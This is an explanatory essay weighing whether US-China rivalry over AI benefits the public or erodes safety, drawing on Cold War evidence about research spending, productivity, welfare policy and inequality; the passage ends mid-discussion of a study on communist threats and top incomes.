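# Does great-power rivalry over AI benefit the public or erode safety?

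## What does each side claim, and what would count as evidence?

The United States and China develop nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and each government treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. They are in a rivalry, a sustained competition between two great powers for security, wealth and standing that need not have a defined end point. The Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ended in 1991, was also a rivalry.

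Some people expect great-power rivalry over AI to help ordinary people, because they believe the Cold War led governments to fund science, new technology and better social policy. Others expect governments and companies to cut corners on safety to stay ahead, and to hide the information that would let both sides slow down.

### What the two countries compete over

The American frontier labs, which build the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* puts the best Chinese models several months or more behind the best American ones. Chinese labs often release models with open weights, meaning they publish the numbers that make up a trained model so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it.

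The American advantage is larger in chips. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, estimated in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, that US firms control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power ("compute") and Chinese firms about 10 percent. Washington protects that lead with export controls, which limit the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But it has wavered on the policy, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

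The Chinese and US militaries also want AI. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviews 62 academic publications along with policy documents. It describes a Chinese military moving towards "intelligentized warfare" and a Pentagon awarding multi-billion-dollar contracts to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle.

The White House set out the Trump administration's approach in *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025). The plan opens by declaring that the country "is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its introduction compares this race with the one to the Moon. A race here means a competition in which arriving first brings a large extra reward, so competitors prize speed itself. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security. The White House proposed to remove regulations, build data centres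 and power supply, export American AI to allies and enforce the chip controls more strictly. It promised the public high-paying construction jobs and medical and industrial breakthroughs that would raise living standards. The plan also listed research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

Democrats also describe AI as a race. In *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (2026), Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona sets a different finish line, economic opportunity for all Americans.

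### The case that rivalry benefits the public

The argument has four links. The first is that legislators who fear a rival vote for spending they would otherwise refuse. *Here's why our new cold war with China could be a good thing*, a 2021 Los Angeles Times column, credits alarm over the Soviet Union with winning Republican support in Congress for the interstate highways in 1956 and the National Defense Education Act in 1958, the first major use of federal dollars to improve education. The columnist hoped rivalry with China would have a similar effect, starting with a bipartisan bill to give the National Science Foundation $100 billion for technology research. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, called for a new "Sputnik spirit", a reference to the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 shocked Americans. When DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer told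 the Senate that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment", as Liu and Widder (2026) recount in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*.

Fear of China does not always lead the US government to support research funding. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* points out that Trump proposed to cut the National Institutes of Health by nearly 40 percent and the National Science Foundation by 56 percent.

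Next, the money has to produce knowledge. Public research spending may attract private spending, which economists call crowding in, or displace it, which they call crowding out. A government laboratory that hires engineers a company was about to recruit adds little. Almost any government purchase can raise economic output for a while, and the rise in output for each dollar the government spends is called the fiscal multiplier. Even a factory that invents nothing has a multiplier, so a boom around a new arms factory doesn't show that the money produced knowledge.

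Then the knowledge has to spread. A spillover is a benefit from research that reaches people or firms other than those who paid for it or did it. Economists look for signs of spillovers in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour or capital does not explain. Rivalry supports the earlier links but hinders this one, because governments do not want the other side to benefit. *America's AI Action Plan*, the government's web page for the plan, lists stopping adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation" as a goal, and Kellogg Insight's *Can America Win the New Race for Scientific Leadership* describes new security rules that limit cross-border academic relationships and the movement of scientists.

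The last link is political. In regime competition, political systems compete to show that they give their citizens a better life, so a government has a reason to court its own people. President Joe Biden's National Security Council wrote in 2021 that the best way to outcompete China was "to invest in our people, our economy and our democracy". Interviewed in *Proponents of the ‘New Cold War’ Misread the Dangers of the Old One* (Kuo, 2025), the historian Michael Brenes granted that the Cold War gave Americans well-paid defence jobs and a push towards racial equality, but argued that rivalry with China today cannot create jobs on the scale needed to revive the American welfare state.

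Some of the hoped-for benefit would not come through public budgets. The economist Dean Baker, in CounterPunch's *Is Chinese AI the Remedy to Inequality?* (2026), expects cheap Chinese models to force prices down, so that users rather than AI companies keep most of the gains. This is an argument for competition between firms, and it would hold whichever country the cheap models came from.

### The case that rivalry erodes safety

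On this view, if leaders believe that the first country to build a very powerful system will dominate the other, a delay of a few months looks like a disaster. *Let’s compete with China on AI social impact* (Elgan, 2026) collects examples of this thinking from September 2026. Trump told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China pulled ahead, "nothing else matters".

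Caution, meanwhile, slows developers down. A safety margin is the time, money and performance that a developer gives up to make failure less likely. Part of it goes to safety testing, in which the developer or outside evaluators check whether a system is safe to use. A lab that spends two extra months testing a model gives a less careful competitor two months to catch up or move further ahead.

So each side cuts its safety margin because the other may be doing the same. In *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) write that "Races reward speed, and speed is incompatible with caution." They expect commanders in a race to hand too many decisions to AI systems because people are slower. They also quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who ordered the use of AI in a range of military systems and argued that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".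 Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend.

Secrecy then keeps the two sides from stopping. Each might ease off if it could see the other doing the same, and verification, in which one party checks whether another is keeping an agreement, is meant to make that possible. But a government that regards its labs as military assets will be reluctant to open them to a rival, because the access that reassures the rival also helps it spy. The talks on AI that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, have held in 2026 face this problem.

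Anthropic accepts much of this mechanism but draws a different lesson from it. Its paper *2028* (2026) warns that a neck-and-neck contest would push labs to release models without prudent safety measures and would make governments reluctant to regulate. The company therefore wants a wider American lead. It thinks tighter chip controls and a block on distillation (training one model on the outputs of another) might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that talks with China on safety would go best from that position. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it competes with the Chinese labs whose chip supply it wants to restrict, though that does not make its reasoning wrong.

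Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on developers to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Democracies could slow only by the amount of their lead, in Amodei's view. That makes the argument turn on two lengths of time, the lead and the unfinished safety work, and informed people disagree about both:

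- Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, holds that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead is nowhere near that long, so China would probably have to agree to slow down too.
- Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks months are the wrong measure. The United States has about nine times China's AI compute and could slow down at little cost.
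- Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, fears the lead itself. An overwhelming one might look to Beijing like a closing window, and so like a reason to act against Taiwan or American interests before it shut.

Another gap in the case for a lead is that export controls may give American labs spare months but don't require the labs to use them for testing.

### Is AI a race at all?

Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no finish line like the Moon landing, contrary to what hawks in both governments assume. They add that knowledge leaks, so when the leader speeds up, the follower tends to speed up too. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first model to work through a problem at length before answering, released in September 2024. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and DeepSeek matched it four months later. Arbel and Tokson concede that the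 makers of stealth aircraft and of the most advanced chipmaking machines have stayed ahead for decades, because those products depend on factories and on know-how that nobody can download.

Kahl instead objects that the two countries compete in several fields at once, including frontier models, compute, worldwide adoption, and AI in robots and factories, and that an edge in one does not automatically carry over to the rest. Kahl expects an uneven split, with each country leading in some fields.

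Scott Alexander made an older version of the case in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Nobody "won" electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. The atomic bomb was different because a country either had it or did not. AI would resemble the bomb only if a system reached a threshold and then improved itself extremely fast. Alexander argues that its makers would then have almost no chance to correct its faults. People therefore have little reason to rush if they think AI is an ordinary technology, and the most reason to worry about alignment if they expect a sudden leap.

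The objection is most open to challenge on AI self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let followers catch up. Anthropic expects models that do AI research to turn an advantage in compute into a durable lead. Amodei's observation that progress had been drastically fast since about the summer of 2026 gives some support to Anthropic's view, but fast progress does not show that others cannot copy the leader's gains.

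If the critics are right that there is no real race, the benefit claim is almost unaffected, since it requires a feared rival but not a finish line. A long contest may even suit it better, because basic research takes a long time to produce benefits. The safety claim is weaker, because a developer gains little by skipping tests if coming first brings little extra reward. But believing in a race may be enough to erode safety, since officials who think they are in one will act accordingly, and each country will see the other's investment as proof of hostile intent. Arbel and Tokson hold both that the race is not real and that talk of it erodes safety. The argument that a lead gives a country time is weakened most, because leaking knowledge would shorten any lead.

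### The problem of the counterfactual

In 1958, a few months after Sputnik, the US government founded the Advanced Research Projects Agency, a defence research body. It later paid for the ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet grew. But this does not show that the internet needed a Cold War. In the mid-1960s Donald Davies, at Britain's National Physical Laboratory, independently worked out the ARPANET's basic method of sending data in small packets, with civilian computing in mind. To credit the rivalry, one has to estimate what would have happened without it, including what else the money could have bought. A commentary in The Fulcrum notes that President John F. Kennedy's original science agenda was large-scale desalination of seawater, and nobody can know what inventions that would have produced.

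Accidents raise the same difficulty. A failure during a race may have come from haste or from the ordinary problems of building something new. With AI, the haste itself may have more than one cause. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) distinguishes a race between a handful of companies from a race between two superpowers, and a lab that shortens its testing may be worried about a competitor in the same city. Ferguson believes that easing the race between the superpowers would also ease the one between the companies. Executives' statements about China cannot establish this, because He and Heeks report that critics suspect the industry of invoking the threat to ward off regulation. Better evidence would be a change in how labs behave when the foreign threat grows or shrinks while competition at home stays the same.

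Researchers can sometimes find a natural experiment, in which events outside anyone's control expose some people, firms or places to a cause and spare others that are otherwise alike. For example, a foreign crisis might double military research in some industries for reasons unrelated to how those industries were doing. An economist can measure how much their productivity changed, subtract the change in similar industries that received no increase, and attribute the difference to the money. Economists have studied Cold War research in a similar way. Even a clean result measures only the effect of the spending. Determining whether the government would have spent the money without a rival requires separate evidence, such as budget debates from before and after the threat appeared.

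There is less evidence on safety, because serious accidents are rare and governments hide them. Accident records and documents from the time can show whether officials knowingly accepted a danger in order to keep pace. Formal models of racing can show, under their assumptions, when a competitor would gain by cutting corners, and experiments can test whether people cut corners in those conditions.

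Both claims could be true. The benefit claim concerns knowledge, incomes and public services, and the safety claim concerns the chance and size of failures, so a rivalry could bring public benefits while also making failures more likely or more severe. For example, fear of a rival could lead a legislature to fund a laboratory and the laboratory's director to skip a test. Economic data cannot settle the safety question, because a country may run a small yearly risk of catastrophe for decades without any effect on its growth figures.

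## Did Cold War research spending make the public richer?

The launch of Sputnik on 4 October 1957 surprised the American public, though American intelligence had expected it. Public alarm grew on 6 December, when Project Vanguard, the first American attempt to put a satellite into orbit, failed on live television. A month later President Dwight Eisenhower told Congress that the Soviets were "waging total cold war", in trade, science and education as well as in arms.

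Within a year the US government set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) for military projects and the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) for civilian spaceflight. In September 1958 Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages.

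The largest sums came after May 1961, when Kennedy committed the United States to an all-out space race by proposing to land a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Eisenhower had wanted the country to be a leader in space but had not committed it to such a race. According to *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), NASA's budget rose from roughly $7 billion in 1961 to $51 billion in 1966, in 2021 prices, or from 0.9 to 4.4 percent of all federal spending. Its contractors employed about 30,000 people in 1960 and 377,000 in 1965.

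In the 1960s, the federal government spent about 2 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) on research and development, and business spent about 1 percent. Pethokoukis (2025) points out in *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* that these proportions are now reversed. Early in the Cold War, most of the federal money went to the Defense Department and NASA. Military projects have taken a little more than half of government research spending since 1945, according to the figures Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) use in *The Returns to Government R&D*.

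The funding fell quickly. NASA's budget peaked three years before the first Moon landing. By 1970 its share of federal spending had fallen to 1.9 percent, and from 1975 it stayed at 1 percent or less. Congress also cut military research once the country had its nuclear missiles, submarines and bombers in place. According to Fieldhouse and Mertens, these two cuts explain much of the fall in federal research spending since the late 1960s.

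Some of the efforts associated with Sputnik began before its launch. The Vanguard satellite program was already under way, and the National Science Foundation, founded in 1950, had begun funding a new high-school physics course in 1956. Astronomy magazine describes scientists of the period pressing schools to teach experiments and data analysis instead of "refrigerator physics", the science of household appliances. The biggest change in federal research funding came even earlier, during the Second World War. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, found that the federal government funded very little research outside agriculture before the war. At the height of the war, it funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, almost twice the share at the Cold War's peak.

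### What the Moon programme did for the places that built it

NASA chose contractors for their competence. If a county's aircraft industry boomed after winning NASA contracts, the agency may have picked an industry that was about to boom anyway. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley therefore needed a measure, independent of NASA's choices, of which places were suited to space work.

Kantor and Whalley used declassified Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) reports to identify the technologies that Soviet engineers used in space. Those engineers had no reason to consider the economic prospects of American counties. Kantor and Whalley searched for the same technical terms in American patents from before 1958 and scored each industry in each county by how closely its patents resembled the Soviet programme. A high score meant that a county's aircraft industry, for example, was already suited to space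 work before anyone expected a space race.

Kantor and Whalley compared how high-scoring and low-scoring places changed after 1958. They then checked whether the gap was wider in electronics and transport equipment, which received almost nine-tenths of NASA's spending on manufacturing contracts, than in other industries. Their data cover 19 industries in 86 urban counties between 1947 and 1992. The two groups had followed similar paths before 1958, which makes it more likely that the later gap came from NASA.

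*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), the published version, reports "only modest economic effects". In an interview with the American Economic Association (*Technological spillovers*, 2025), Kantor said that employment, capital and value added (the value of a firm's output minus the materials it buys) grew by some 35 to 50 percent in the favoured industries. But other industries in the same county did not gain, and neither did neighbouring counties. The contractors grew larger without becoming more productive. The effects in the late 1980s were not much bigger than those in the 1960s.

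Kantor and Whalley estimate a fiscal multiplier of about 0.3, meaning a dollar of NASA spending raised output by about 30 cents. Florida State University, where Kantor teaches, compares this with 0.6 to 0.8 for government spending in general. The 2023 working paper gave a multiplier of 1.6, so accounts of the study written before the final version was published make the Moon programme look like much better value than the final figures do.

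Kantor says little spilled over because the Moon programme was an engineering feat that "cobbled together ideas that were already existing". It sped up work on integrated circuits, digital communications and computer simulation, but produced few new scientific ideas for other industries to use. Whalley concludes that people should judge a mission by how much they value completing it. By that standard, the programme succeeded for Americans who wanted to beat the Soviet Union to the Moon, even if it did little for growth.

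The study covers only manufacturing, so it misses gains in weather forecasting, telecommunications and other services. It also omits NASA's own research centres and its grants to universities, though universities accounted for under 2 percent of the people working on the programme in 1965.

A study of the whole economy found more favourable results. *The macroeconomic spillovers from space activity* (Corrado, Grassi and colleagues, 2023) divides the American economy into a space sector and everything else. Its model, fitted to data from 1960 to 2018, allows space production to speed up or slow down the arrival of new technologies. The results suggest positive spillovers, strongest from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. Summarising this work in *Space exploration and economic growth*, Corrado, Cropper and Rao (2023) report that space activity in the 1960s and 1970s raised GDP by an average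 of 2.2 percent after 20 years, and later activity raised it by about 0.9 percent.

This evidence is weaker than Kantor and Whalley's because there is no similar American economy without a Moon programme to use as a comparison. Space spending boomed in the same decades as motorway building, university expansion and the first computers, so a two-sector model's estimate of the growth due to space can easily include growth that came from the others.

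### Does military research draw in private money?

In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) tested whether government research funding, particularly military funding, crowds out private research. Their data cover industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years, according to their article for LSE. They also used data on French firms that do research.

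Governments tend to support industries that are already growing or in trouble, so the three economists used swings in military budgets as a natural experiment. They predicted each industry's research funding from changes in military research budgets, and used only that predicted part to explain what private firms did next.

Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10 percent, firms raised their own research spending by 5 to 6 percent. The additional private research made them more productive. Firms in the same industry in other countries also spent more on research, so some of the benefit crossed borders. Those countries were mostly American allies, so the result does not show that research leaks to an adversary.

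The dollar value of the percentages depends on how much the government and firms already spend. In an industry where the government spends $1 billion and firms spend $3 billion, an extra $100 million of public money would draw in $150 million to $180 million of private money. In the 1960s, the US government spent twice as much on research as business did, so at the same percentages each extra public dollar would draw in only 25 to 30 cents of private research spending.

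The study is also only partly about the Cold War. ITIF (2019), a Washington think tank, notes that the study uses the sharp rise in military research after 2001. Firms then may have been better or worse placed to use military research than firms in 1960.

### Reading the motives behind seventy years of budgets

Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens studied the whole federal research budget in a paper most recently revised in December 2025. They collected data on the research money Congress approved for five agencies between 1947 and 2019 and identified 257 large changes. For each change, they read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why politicians had made it.

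Forty-six of the changes were responses to the state of the economy, such as a stimulus package in a recession. Fieldhouse and Mertens excluded these because a recession may itself affect later productivity. The rest were prompted by such things as Sputnik, fear of a Soviet lead in missiles, Nixon's "war on cancer" and the effort to map the human genome. They followed the economy for 15 years after each change, using earlier trends in productivity, private research and share prices to account for what would probably have happened anyway.

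Productivity did not change for several years after an increase in nondefence research. The number of researchers rose first, after about three years, and valuable patents followed after about seven. After 15 years, an increase large enough to raise the government's stock of research knowledge by 1 percent had raised total factor productivity in business by about 0.2 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute roughly one-fifth of the growth in business productivity since the Second World War to nondefence government research.

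They put the return on that research at 140 to 210 percent a year. At the lower figure, an extra dollar's worth of public research knowledge adds $1.40 to national output every year until the knowledge goes out of date. For comparison, the Congressional Budget Office estimates that public infrastructure returns about 12 percent.

Readers may doubt returns this high, so Fieldhouse and Mertens offer a cross-check. Other economists have estimated that all American research, public and private, returns about 67 percent. If nondefence research returns 171 percent, the figure Fieldhouse and Mertens prefer, and military research returns nothing, then private research must return about 56 percent to give that average. A separate study of American firms estimated 55 percent. The agreement is reassuring, although it depends on a pessimistic assumption about military research. Their follow-up paper,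 *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (2025), concludes that their estimates broadly fit the earlier evidence.

They could not determine even whether the long-run effect of defence research was positive or negative. Productivity rose between about two and eight years after funding increased, but the gain then disappeared. For each extra dollar in the stock of military research, the stock of private research rose by up to 85 cents after about five years, then fell as much as 88 cents below where it would otherwise have been. The crowding-in that Moretti and colleagues found may therefore be temporary, at least in the United States.

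### Why a multiplier and a rate of return can point in opposite directions

Kantor and Whalley's multiplier of 0.3 is hard to compare with Fieldhouse and Mertens's 171 percent return on research. A multiplier usually covers only the years when the government is spending the money, while the return on research measures the later gains to anyone who uses the resulting knowledge.

Suppose the government spends $100 million on each of two projects. The first is a barracks in a town with many unemployed builders. Local output rises by $120 million that year, which gives a multiplier of 1.2. Nobody learns anything new from the barracks, so its return as research is zero.

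The second project is a laboratory. It hires engineers who already had jobs, so their old employers produce less and total output rises by only $30 million, a multiplier of 0.3. Eight years later, other firms adopt one of the laboratory's methods and produce $20 million more each year for 20 years, a total of $400 million. Money received sooner can be invested, so we discount future income at 7 percent a year, which makes these gains worth about $123 million on the day the laboratory opens. The laboratory therefore more than repays its cost, although its multiplier is only a quarter of the barracks'.

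Economists can also convert a return into a long-run multiplier. Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that research knowledge loses 16 percent of its value each year. To keep a dollar's worth of it up to date therefore costs 16 cents a year, and the dollar could have earned 7 cents elsewhere. The yearly cost is 23 cents and the yearly benefit is $1.71:

1.71 ÷ (0.16 + 0.07) ≈ 7.43

On this measure, each dollar of nondefence research eventually yields $7.43 of output. The same laboratory could in principle have a multiplier of 0.3 while it is hiring and 7.43 over its lifetime, but this does not fully reconcile the two studies. Kantor and Whalley also looked for delayed gains, and found none in the more than 20 years they followed output after the first Moon landing.

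### Research contracts from an actual war

Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat studied even more urgent government spending. Between 1940 and 1945, the Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in today's money. The work contributed to radar, rockets, early computing and the mass production of penicillin.

Gross and Sampat defined a cluster as one technology in one county, such as electronics in Middlesex County, Massachusetts. They measured the share of each cluster's 1940s inventions that the wartime office had funded. Before the war, clusters that would later receive a lot of money grew at similar rates to those that would receive none. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year than the unfunded ones.

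Middlesex was the centre of radar research. Its output of electronics inventions rose almost thirtyfold during the Second World War, then fell nearly to its old level. It then grew rapidly, reaching ten times the pre-war level by 1960.

Gross and Sampat found that the clusters benefited from continued federal money but did not depend on it to grow. The wartime contractors and inventors did not account for the growth either. New companies started up, others moved in, and inventors learned from the people around them. Employment and the number of new firms also rose in related industries.

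Some of this activity may have moved from other parts of the country, in which case the nation gained less than the clusters did. Gross and Sampat looked beyond local effects by comparing American patenting with foreign patenting. They found that American patenting had grown over 50 percent more by 1970 in the technologies that the wartime office had funded most heavily. This is good evidence that the contracts shifted American invention towards electronics and communications, but weaker evidence about living standards, because patents vary widely in value and some are worth nothing.

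The wartime results also complicate Kantor's explanation for the Moon programme's small spillovers. The radar engineers, like NASA's contractors, did applied work to a deadline, yet their work helped create new industries. One difference may be that radar and electronics were younger fields in 1940 than aerospace engineering was in 1961, with more left to discover. Another is that after the war the radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published its once-secret methods in 28 volumes, which any company could buy.

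### Chips, the internet and GPS

People who credit the Cold War with modern technology are usually thinking of particular inventions, and the armed forces helped some of these more by buying them than by funding the research.

The integrated circuit, or chip, is the best example. Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented it in 1958 and 1959 with company money. The first chips cost too much for most civilian products, but the designers of the Minuteman II missile and the Apollo spacecraft's computer needed light, reliable electronics and could pay for them. In the early 1960s military and space programmes bought most of the chips that American firms made. Manufacturers learned to make chips cheaply by filling these orders, and by the end of the decade commercial customers were buying most of them. Companies would probably have found civilian buyers in time, but the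 missile and Moon programmes brought the price down sooner.

The military also paid to develop the internet. Donald Davies had worked out the same basic method, packet switching, in Britain, but ARPA built a large working network, starting in 1969. It then supported the common rules that let separate networks exchange data, and published them for anyone to use. The National Science Foundation extended the network to more universities in the 1980s, and commercial traffic followed in the 1990s. A civilian agency could have done this work, but in the 1960s none had both the budget and the desire.

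The strongest case for rivalry is the Global Positioning System (GPS). After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, physicists at Johns Hopkins University worked out the satellite's orbit from changes in the pitch of its radio signal. A colleague realised that a submarine could use the same method in reverse to find its own position from a satellite. The US Navy built a navigation system on that principle, and the Defense Department began GPS in 1973. In 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Ronald Reagan promised civilians free use of the system, though the military deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. Private investors had little reason to launch the satellites, because no company could have charged for a signal that anyone with a receiver can pick up. Corrado and colleagues credit satellite positioning with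 large effects on shipping and trade.

Examples like these overstate the average benefit, because people remember the successes and forget the military projects that led nowhere. But the statistical work can understate it. The commercial internet came more than 20 years after the ARPANET started, and civilians waited even longer for the full accuracy of GPS, so a study that follows each budget increase for 15 years would miss most of their value. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that the spillovers from military research may take longer to arrive.

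### Why does NASA look good in one study and poor in another?

Fieldhouse and Mertens count NASA as nondefence, and it supplied some of the largest budget changes in their data. When they tested NASA alone, they found that business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 percent after a budget increase, as it did after nondefence increases in general, though it took longer. Kantor and Whalley found no productivity gain from the same programme.

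Part of the explanation is that Fieldhouse and Mertens measured national productivity, while Kantor and Whalley compared manufacturing across counties. Suppose suppliers learned a better way to test electronic parts to meet NASA's demands, and every factory in the country was using it within ten years. National productivity would rise, and Fieldhouse and Mertens would detect the gain. Kantor and Whalley would see no difference between a county with NASA contractors and one without, because both would have improved. They would also miss benefits to airlines, broadcasters or banks, which count towards national productivity but do not appear in manufacturing data.

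This does not fully justify the larger estimate. Kantor and Whalley also compared industries at the national level and found that those working for NASA grew after Sputnik without becoming more productive. Any large national benefit must therefore have reached other industries without raising productivity in the ones that did the work. That is possible, and GPS is a similar case, but knowledge tends to help nearby firms first, as it did in the wartime clusters.

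National data can make it hard to separate the effect of research spending from other changes. NASA's budget rose steeply once and fell steeply once, and productivity growth was fast before the fall and slow after it. Other things changed at about the same time, including oil prices and the pace of road building. Fieldhouse and Mertens control for much of this, but much of the statistical certainty in their overall result for nondefence research comes from the space race years. The result becomes only marginally significant when they drop the late 1950s and early 1960s from the data.

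NASA published freely and ran a programme to pass its technology to industry, so secrecy does not explain the gap over NASA. Secrecy may help explain why military research does worse than civilian research in national data, because firms cannot build on research they are not allowed to read. The kind of work also matters. In the decomposition by Fieldhouse and Mertens, up to 32 cents of each extra nondefence dollar went to basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular product in mind. Each extra defence dollar went mainly to development (up to 66 cents), which includes work such as designing a particular missile, and that design has few other uses.

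Kantor and Whalley have the cleaner comparison, and it makes the popular claim that the Moon programme drove prosperity hard to believe. Their result does not extend to public research in general. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA, they find that the remaining nondefence budget, which paid for medical, university and energy research, still raises productivity by about 0.2 percent, though with a wider margin of error.

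### Was it the rivalry or the money?

Public research spending made Americans richer, and it could do so without a rival. Medical research, for example, grew because voters feared cancer and heart disease. No study here finds that the Moon programme outperformed the rest of the civilian research budget, as we would expect if rivalry made research more productive.

Rivalry persuaded Congress to pay for research. It is hard to imagine NASA receiving 4.4 percent of the federal budget without the Soviet Union. The alarm seems to have increased funding for civilian science as well. After an increase in military research, the stock of federal nondefence research grew by up to 93 cents for each dollar added to the military stock. Fieldhouse and Mertens cannot tell whether the military increase led to the civilian one or the same scare produced both. Nobody has a reliable estimate of what Congress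 would have spent on research with no Soviet threat, but spending was already rising before Sputnik, which suggests that the amount would have been well above zero.

Rivalry also directed much of the money to weapons. Even if military research did nothing for civilians, the average return on all government research since the war would be about 80 percent a year, based on Fieldhouse and Mertens's preferred figure, because civilian research earned so much. That is higher than the usual estimates for private research but less than half of what civilian research earned alone, so a government that could have raised the same sum for civilian science would have served the public better. Whether any American government could have done so is a political question, and the record after the Moon landing is discouraging.

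As the threat began to seem less urgent, Congress let both civilian and military research spending decline. Business productivity grew by about 2 percent a year between 1947 and 1969, but by only about 1 percent a year over the next two decades. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute between a fifth and a quarter of that slowdown to the slower growth of government research.

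## Did the Cold War improve social policy, jobs and public health?

Government research took years to affect most people's lives, but the Cold War also affected them sooner, through pensions, jobs in aircraft plants and the draft. Historians and economists have suggested three ways in which rivalry with the Soviet Union helped ordinary people in the West. Governments improved welfare benefits to keep their citizens loyal. Arms production and the draft raised demand for workers without much education. Racial segregation embarrassed the United States abroad, which gave the federal government a reason to oppose it at home.

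### Welfare as a defence against communism

Communist governments promised everyone a job, which appealed to West Europeans who remembered the mass unemployment of the 1930s. In France and Italy, large Communist parties competed for their votes. The historian Eric Hobsbawm argued in 1990 that, whatever Stalin did to the Russians, he "was good for the common people in ...", because fear of communism had given Western workers social security and full employment.

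West Germany fits this account well. When Chancellor Konrad Adenauer announced a broad welfare reform in 1953, one of his reasons was to keep the country attractive to people in communist East Germany. Four years later his government sharply raised pensions and tied them to wages. East Germany was under even greater pressure, because about 3.6 million people left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961.

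Obinger and Schmitt (2011), in *Guns and Butter?*, tested whether European countries raised social spending by more when the rival bloc had just raised its own. They collected figures on spending such as pensions, health care and unemployment benefits in 16 West European and five Eastern Bloc countries between 1961 and 1989. For a Western country in 1975, for example, they measured rivalry by the average change in social spending in the five Eastern countries in 1974. They adjusted for each country's wealth, growth, employment, elderly population and existing level of spending.

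Across the whole sample, social spending rose faster after it had increased in the rival bloc. The link was strong in the 1970s, weaker in the 1980s and absent in the 1960s. Obinger and Schmitt suggest that competition was mainly military in the 1960s and moved into other fields once relations between the superpowers improved. For the Western countries alone, they found no significant link over the full period, but they did find one in the 1970s.

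Two of their results are hard to reconcile with Hobsbawm's argument. Countries close to the Iron Curtain did not respond more strongly than distant ones, and countries with large Communist parties did not respond more strongly than others. Fear of communism should have been greatest in those places, so if it was the cause, they should have responded most strongly.

The method also has a weakness, because it gives every Western country the same score for Eastern spending in any given year. An event that affected both blocs could therefore look like competition between them. Obinger and Schmitt allowed for the oil crises of the 1970s and for common trends, and still found the link. But their data begin four years after Adenauer's pension reform and omit East Germany, so they miss the period and the country for which the case for regime competition looks strongest.

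### Communist threats and the incomes of the rich

In *The Threat of Communism during Cold War*, Sant’Anna and Weller (2019) looked at inequality instead of spending. They expected the wealthy to accept higher wages and taxes when revolution seemed close. Their sample covers 17 rich countries from 1950 to 1990. They left out the United States because it influenced the course of the Cold War, so its own policies might have partly caused the threats it faced.

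To measure the threat, they listed 41 events, including the Cuban Revolution, the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia and the fall of Hanoi. They gave more weight to events closer to a country's capital by dividing 1,000 by the distance in kilometres, so an event 500 kilometres away added 2 points to the country's score and one 5,000 kilometres away added 0.2. They compared these scores with the share of income that later went to the richest 1 percent, after removing fixed differences between countries, changes common to all of them and each country's long-term trend.

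Each extra point on the threat score was associated with a fall of about 0.07 percentage points in the top 1 percent's share of income. By this estimate, the Soviet suppression of the 1953 rising in East Berlin lowered the share by 0.08 percentage points in France and 0.19 in Denmark. These effects are small, given that the share averaged about 8 percent, with a range of under 4 to over 12 percent. Even the highest threat score in the data would account for a fall of only about half a percentage point.

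Sant’Anna and Weller found that strong unions, strikes and Communist members of parliament were associated with lower top incomes mainly when the threat score was high. Employers may have conceded more to unions when they feared something worse. As a check, Sant’Anna and Weller also tested involvement in wars between states and, for the years after 1990, major terrorist attacks, and found that neither had a measurable effect on inequality.

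Sant'Anna and Weller's list includes events that provoked different kinds of fear. A revolution in Cuba might have encouraged West European radicals, while the Soviet invasion of Hungary probably made communism less attractive to them. The events also cluster in the late 1940s and early 1950s, when countries near the Iron Curtain were recovering from the Second World War and might have become more equal anyway. They controlled for war deaths, but this addresses only part of that problem.

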